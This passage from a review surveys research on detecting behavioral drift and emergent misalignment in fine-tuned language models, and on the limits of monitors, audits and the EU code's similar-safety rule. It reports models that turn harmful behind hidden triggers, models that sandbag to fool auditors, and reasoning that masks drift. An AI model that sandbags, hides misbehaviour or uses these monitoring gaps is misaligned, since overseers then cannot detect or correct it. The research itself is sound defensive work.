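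A second experiment from the same group shows the limits of this protection. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which every user who proposed an answer was right. The model got better at math, but it also became more willing to agree with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of correcting people about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors, while examples about capital cities did not.

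Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, offer some guidance on which prompts to include. They built harmful datasets for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give a misaligned answer when asked for financial advice than when asked to summarize a medical article. A developer with room for only a few hundred prompts should probably vary the tasks before the topics, although Askin and colleagues didn't test this with a KL penalty.

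Askin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a harmful model on good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero. The experiment on divisors measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Askin and colleagues repaired an already harmful model and averaged over a broad set of questions, while the forum researchers tried to prevent a specific bad habit during training. The broad average could also miss the kind of trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found, and so could a KL penalty measured only on ordinary prompts.

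### Distance in weights

Comparing models by their weights avoids having to choose prompts, since the weights are the same for every prompt, but a small change in weights can have a large effect on behavior. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of a study by Soligo and colleagues, becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change in weights than becoming harmful in only one domain, and the result is more stable. A penalty on weight change could therefore favor the more dangerous of two models that fit the training data equally well. Soligo and colleagues were able to suppress the general harmfulness with a KL penalty, but it returned after very little training without the penalty.

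Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a narrow solution, by varying how the size of the updates rose and fell while they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. None of the runs learned the advice equally well while behaving clearly better on other questions. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. This is consistent with one broad change that affects many kinds of prompt, though they tested only a few ways of training.

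The most direct comparison of distances in outputs, activations and weights comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small network to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could reach the same accuracy in many ways, some much closer to the original than others.

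The table shows how well each kind of distance predicted the forgetting. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect prediction. All the output measures used digit images from the new task.

| Distance from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(reference‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖reference) | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| Weights, depending on the formula | 0.34–0.58 |
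| Activations, depending on the formula | 0.52–0.55 |

Large changes in weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. To test whether KL divergence explained the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the network least in KL and trained it on those. The network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which had forgotten less than one trained on arbitrary correct labels.

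The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues got an R² of 0.71 with a 3-billion-parameter model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a larger KL(reference‖new) didn't always mean a greater loss of performance. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which would give an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit.

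A model can also keep its skills while its character changes. The GPT-4o model that became harmful when fish came up did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a developer who checked only for forgetting would have missed the change.

Training data can look harmless and still make a model misaligned. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, but another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The misalignment shows up on questions unrelated to numbers, so a developer who measured KL only on number sequences could easily miss it. Askin and colleagues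 found that misalignment can spread even when the new model writes all the training text itself and the harmful model only scores the tokens.

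## Drift monitors and tests for changed behavior

Only the people training a model can apply a penalty on distance, and only during training. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether a model has changed has to use drift monitors and behavioral tests to compare the finished versions. These can also detect changes that don't come from training, such as a new system prompt or a provider's switch to a cheaper model.

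### A test that bets on a difference

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for one behavior at a time that needs only the models' outputs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a scorer that rates each output for the behavior from 0 to 1. For toxicity, this can be an automatic classifier.
2. Give the same prompt to the old model and the new one, and score both outputs. Call the scores b and b′.
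3. Start with an imaginary fortune W of 1. After each prompt, multiply W by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/exp(ε). Here φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, that bets on how the scores differ. Its values stay between −½ and ½. The tolerance ε is the size of change the auditor is willing to ignore.
4. Report a change as soon as W reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

If the two models behave alike, no betting rule can raise the expected value of W above 1. By Ville's inequality, W then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check W after every prompt and stop at any time, without the extra false alarms this would cause in an ordinary significance test.

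Suppose the scorer gives 1 to toxic outputs and 0 to the rest, and that the old model's outputs are toxic 5% of the time and the new model's 15%. Once the network has learned this difference, it might set φ to −0.25 for toxic outputs and 0.25 for harmless ones. With ε = 0, W then grows by half when only the new model's output is toxic, which happens on 14% of prompts, and halves when only the old model's output is toxic, which happens on 4%. At that rate, W reaches 20 after about 106 prompts. If both models were toxic 5% of the time, gains and losses would be equally common.

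Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved 10 versions of each along the way. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks and set ε to 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only the model's sampling settings. The test flagged all five versions. The most toxic model in the comparison was a version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, rather than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

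For translation, they set ε to 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with plain prompts and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. After only 100 samples, the test had detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs. The difference was easy to detect because Aya's average translation score was 0.297 and Llama's was 0.168. The result also shows that the test detects improvements as well as deterioration.

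The tolerance can cause the test to miss rare harms. Richter and colleagues measure distance as the largest gap in average φ that any permitted network could find. Because φ stays between −½ and ½, this distance can't exceed the TV between the two models' scores. In the running example, raising a harmful action's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ gives a TV of 0.001, well below a tolerance of 0.0038. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers this change, so the test has at most a 5% chance of ever reporting it, however many samples it gets.

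Setting ε to 0 removes that obstacle, but W still can't double on a single prompt. Reaching 20 requires at least five harmful outputs, which would take about 5,000 prompts on average, and more while the network is learning what to bet on. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only in response to a particular trigger.

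### Silent changes in models served online

Most people use language models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's computers. The provider can change the model without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to detect such changes. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over several requests. It then tests whether the difference between two periods is larger than random regroupings of the same data would produce.

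In tests on altered copies of five open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Updates made with LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights, were harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for two earlier methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 online models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

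Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only a model's text output to detect changes, because only 23% of the models they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, so repeating a prompt normally gives the same answer. On a few prompts, however, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the answer varies between runs. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that only one of the two answers still appears.

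The method finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. It samples each prompt it keeps 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the method averages the TV over five prompts. In the field study, a change counted only if this average stayed above 0.5 for at least four days. Of the 53 online models watched for 23 days, eight changed. A public changelog confirmed one case, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

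Neither method shows whether a change matters. A new graphics chip can set off the same alarm as the removal of safety training. The TV on tied prompts also doesn't measure overall change, since it can jump from 0 to 0.5 while the model answers almost every other prompt as before. An auditor can use either method to decide when to run a more expensive test of behavior.

### Checking the test itself

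A test of behavior can also show a change where there is none, or miss a real one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses this with a method from laboratory measurement. Before comparing two models, Kaplan samples the same model twice and checks that the difference is close to zero. Across 40 model setups, the two samples differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points on one set of questions. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

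Kaplan also reports the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six phrasings each, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Better labeling would hardly help, because the AI model that labeled the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variation.

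When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could still be present. This equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. It lets a developer distinguish a model that has barely changed from one that hasn't been tested enough.

To check that the test could detect real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The test questions covered topics unrelated to medicine, such as whether the model would decline resources or access its task didn't require. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. The last row comes from the model's activations.

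| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often it declines, reasoning on, points | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in how often it declines, reasoning off, points | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
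| Internal power-seeking reading, share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

Training on data that was three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect on how often the model refused requests when it could reason before answering, with an equivalence bound of 3 percentage points either way. With reasoning switched off, the same weights showed a 30-point drop in refusals. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid roughly four-fifths of that drop, and even meaningless filler seemed to hide some of it. The reasoning text was about as harmless as the answers, so the model wasn't planning harm and then covering it up.

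Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which used examples without reasoning, mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Whatever the cause, an equivalence bound holds only for the settings tested. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model can pass in its default mode and misbehave in the mode customers use.

An overall score can also miss drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's average over seven kinds of behavior didn't change, although two of the seven clearly did.

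### Persona vectors

The last row of the table comes from a method that uses the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that separates responses showing a trait from responses that don't. Steering adds such a vector during fine-tuning. A monitor uses the vector only for measurement: it runs the old and new models on the same prompts, averages each model's activations, and calculates how far the average has moved in that direction. Chen and colleagues described persona vectors in 2025, and Kaplan used later code by Nghiem and colleagues that tracks seven traits over 115 prompts.

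In Kaplan's experiment, these readings rose steadily as the share of harmful data increased, and they agreed well with behavior when reasoning was off. At 75% harmful data, the readings and that behavior had both reached 71% of their full shift. A developer who looked only at the default answers would have missed the drift that was visible in the activations.

But the readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, although correct advice didn't make the model behave worse. A threshold alarm on the reading would therefore go off for many ordinary fine-tunes. Kaplan could interpret the readings only by comparing them with those of a matched model trained on good data. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds also differed by 16% of the full power-seeking shift,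 so the 20% reading at a quarter harmful data is weak evidence of anything.

A persona vector also misses any change at right angles to it. If a model develops a harmful habit through another mechanism, as happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu held 20 features in place and kept training, the reading may not change. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model because it requires access to the activations.

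### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a model produces harmful output with probability p on each independent sample. The chance that n samples are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. If testers see no harmful output in n samples, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 clean samples. Even then, a service with a million conversations a day could have up to about 100 harmful ones daily.

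That figure assumes a scorer that never misses. Kaplan's scorer recognized only 77% of the answers known to be harmful medical advice, so the same assurance would take about 39,000 samples.

Detecting a rise in a low rate also takes a lot of data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% reliability requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Replies to the same question aren't independent, so a thousand answers to each of eight questions provide much less evidence than one answer to each of 8,000 questions.

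The choice of inputs limits what a test can show even more than the number of samples does. In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, one model became harmful when users mentioned fishing. Thirty thousand clean answers to general questions wouldn't have exposed it. If one prompt in 10,000 from real users triggers a harmful answer, 30,000 prompts drawn at random from real use have a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt, but a fixed list of test questions may never include any.

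Long tasks create situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for long-running work after limited internal use revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. Kaplan also cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

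Drift can also affect only one kind of work. Suppose the old version of a model completed 16% of the items on coding tasks presented as safety research and 16% on matched tasks presented as research on making models more capable. The new version still completes 16% of the items on the capability tasks but only 10% on the safety tasks.

Telling 10% from 16% with 80% reliability takes about 490 independent items of each kind. If a monitor tracked only the average over all coding work, and safety research made up 5% of that work, the same gap would lower the average by just 0.3 points, from 16% to 15.7%. Detecting that would take about 230,000 items from each version. The smaller sample is enough only if someone thinks to separate the tasks by purpose.

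### Amplifying the difference

Model diffing compares two models directly to find out what has changed. One technique makes rare changes common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced it for harmful behavior that training adds by accident and standard tests often miss. The software generates text from an imaginary model that has moved further from the old one than the new one has. For each token, it calculates

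ln p_amplified = ln p_new + k · (ln p_new − ln p_old) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting k = 0 gives the new model, and setting k = 1 applies the whole change a second time.

In the running example, policy A raised the probability of the harmful action from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Repeating that change once multiplies the odds by about 1,000 again, so the action now happens half the time and a few samples will reveal it. Policy B shifted two harmless phrasings from an even split to 70% and 30%, and one repetition moves them only to 84% and 16%. Like a ratio cap, amplification is sensitive to large ratios on rare actions. If training had only doubled the harmful action's probability, it would take about 19 repetitions to make the action this common, and by then everything else that training changed would be greatly exaggerated too.

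Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the same idea to estimate how often a known failure occurs. They start with a model fine-tuned to write more secure code and amplify in reverse, through the original model and beyond, until insecure code becomes common. The steps are:

1. Generate unlabeled text at several strengths and measure its KL divergence from the original model. Use this to guess where the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line.
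2. Pick the highest strength in that range, generate about 1,000 outputs there and count the failures.
3. For each failing output, calculate how quickly its log-probability changes with the strength. The average of these is the slope of the line.
4. Follow the line back to the real models.

In one test, the model had to compare two secret tokens without the time taken revealing anything about them. At a strength of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps back from that strength. If the log of the failure rate fell by 1.5 per step, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. Direct samples of 2,000 outputs from each model usually contain no failures, which puts both rates below 0.15% but can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

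Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured by direct sampling. The method worked down to rates of about 10⁻⁵, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. But one estimate was about eight times too low, which is the dangerous direction, and another was five times too high. All the tests used versions of one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

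KL divergence was informative here. For six fine-tuned versions tested on the same prompt, the failure rate followed nearly the same curve when plotted against KL, across about four orders of magnitude. This probably depends on amplification changing little besides the failure. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that KL could be misleading for longer outputs, which can change in many harmless ways.

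This method estimates the rate of a failure that somebody has already defined. Model diffing is meant to find failures that nobody expected. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that tests written by people cover only risks they have already thought of. Some diffing methods compare the features inside the two models, while others ask a language model to read both models' outputs and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of the approach that reads outputs did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described differences at a more general level. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for differences and then tries to confirm them.

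*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference. This isolates behavior that researchers had planted in a model, which suggests that fine-tuning concentrates such changes in a small part of the weights, even though the total distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to behavior.

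Auditors can still fail when a model hides what it can do. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts a 2025 exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

### The European rule for a similarly safe model

Regulators also need to decide when a new model is close enough to one already assessed. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

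1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model's scores on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

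A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

The second condition limits capabilities, while most of the tests above measure behavior. Limiting capabilities makes sense for risks such as help with building weapons, where a less capable model is usually safer. But fine-tuning can make a model behave much more harmfully without making it more capable. Only the third condition covers that kind of drift, and mainly when the provider knows about it. A provider that tested Kaplan's 75% model only with reasoning on would have seen almost no difference from the model trained on good advice.

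The rule for comparing scores is also less precise than a statistical test. The code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty. It lists large samples and statistical power among the signs of a rigorous evaluation, but doesn't specify how large a difference is negligible or how confident the provider must be. Suppose two models each answer 200 benchmark questions and score 60% and 62%. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +12 points. Showing that the new model is less than 5 points better would take about 1,200 questions per model, even if the two were equally capable.

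The burden of proof also matters. Richter and colleagues' test assumes no change until there is evidence of one, so a model can pass just because the auditor stopped early. Kaplan's equivalence bound puts the burden on whoever claims the models are alike, which better suits an exemption from outside scrutiny. The code partly does the same by requiring a safety margin, but its third condition still treats an absence of known differences as a reason to exempt the model.

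The code is stricter about references. A reference must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. Either way, the provider must know the model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. So a newer model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an older one doesn't seem to qualify as a reference. If so, a provider can't move far from an assessed model through a chain of small exempted steps, the way a policy can under a trust region. If a reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.
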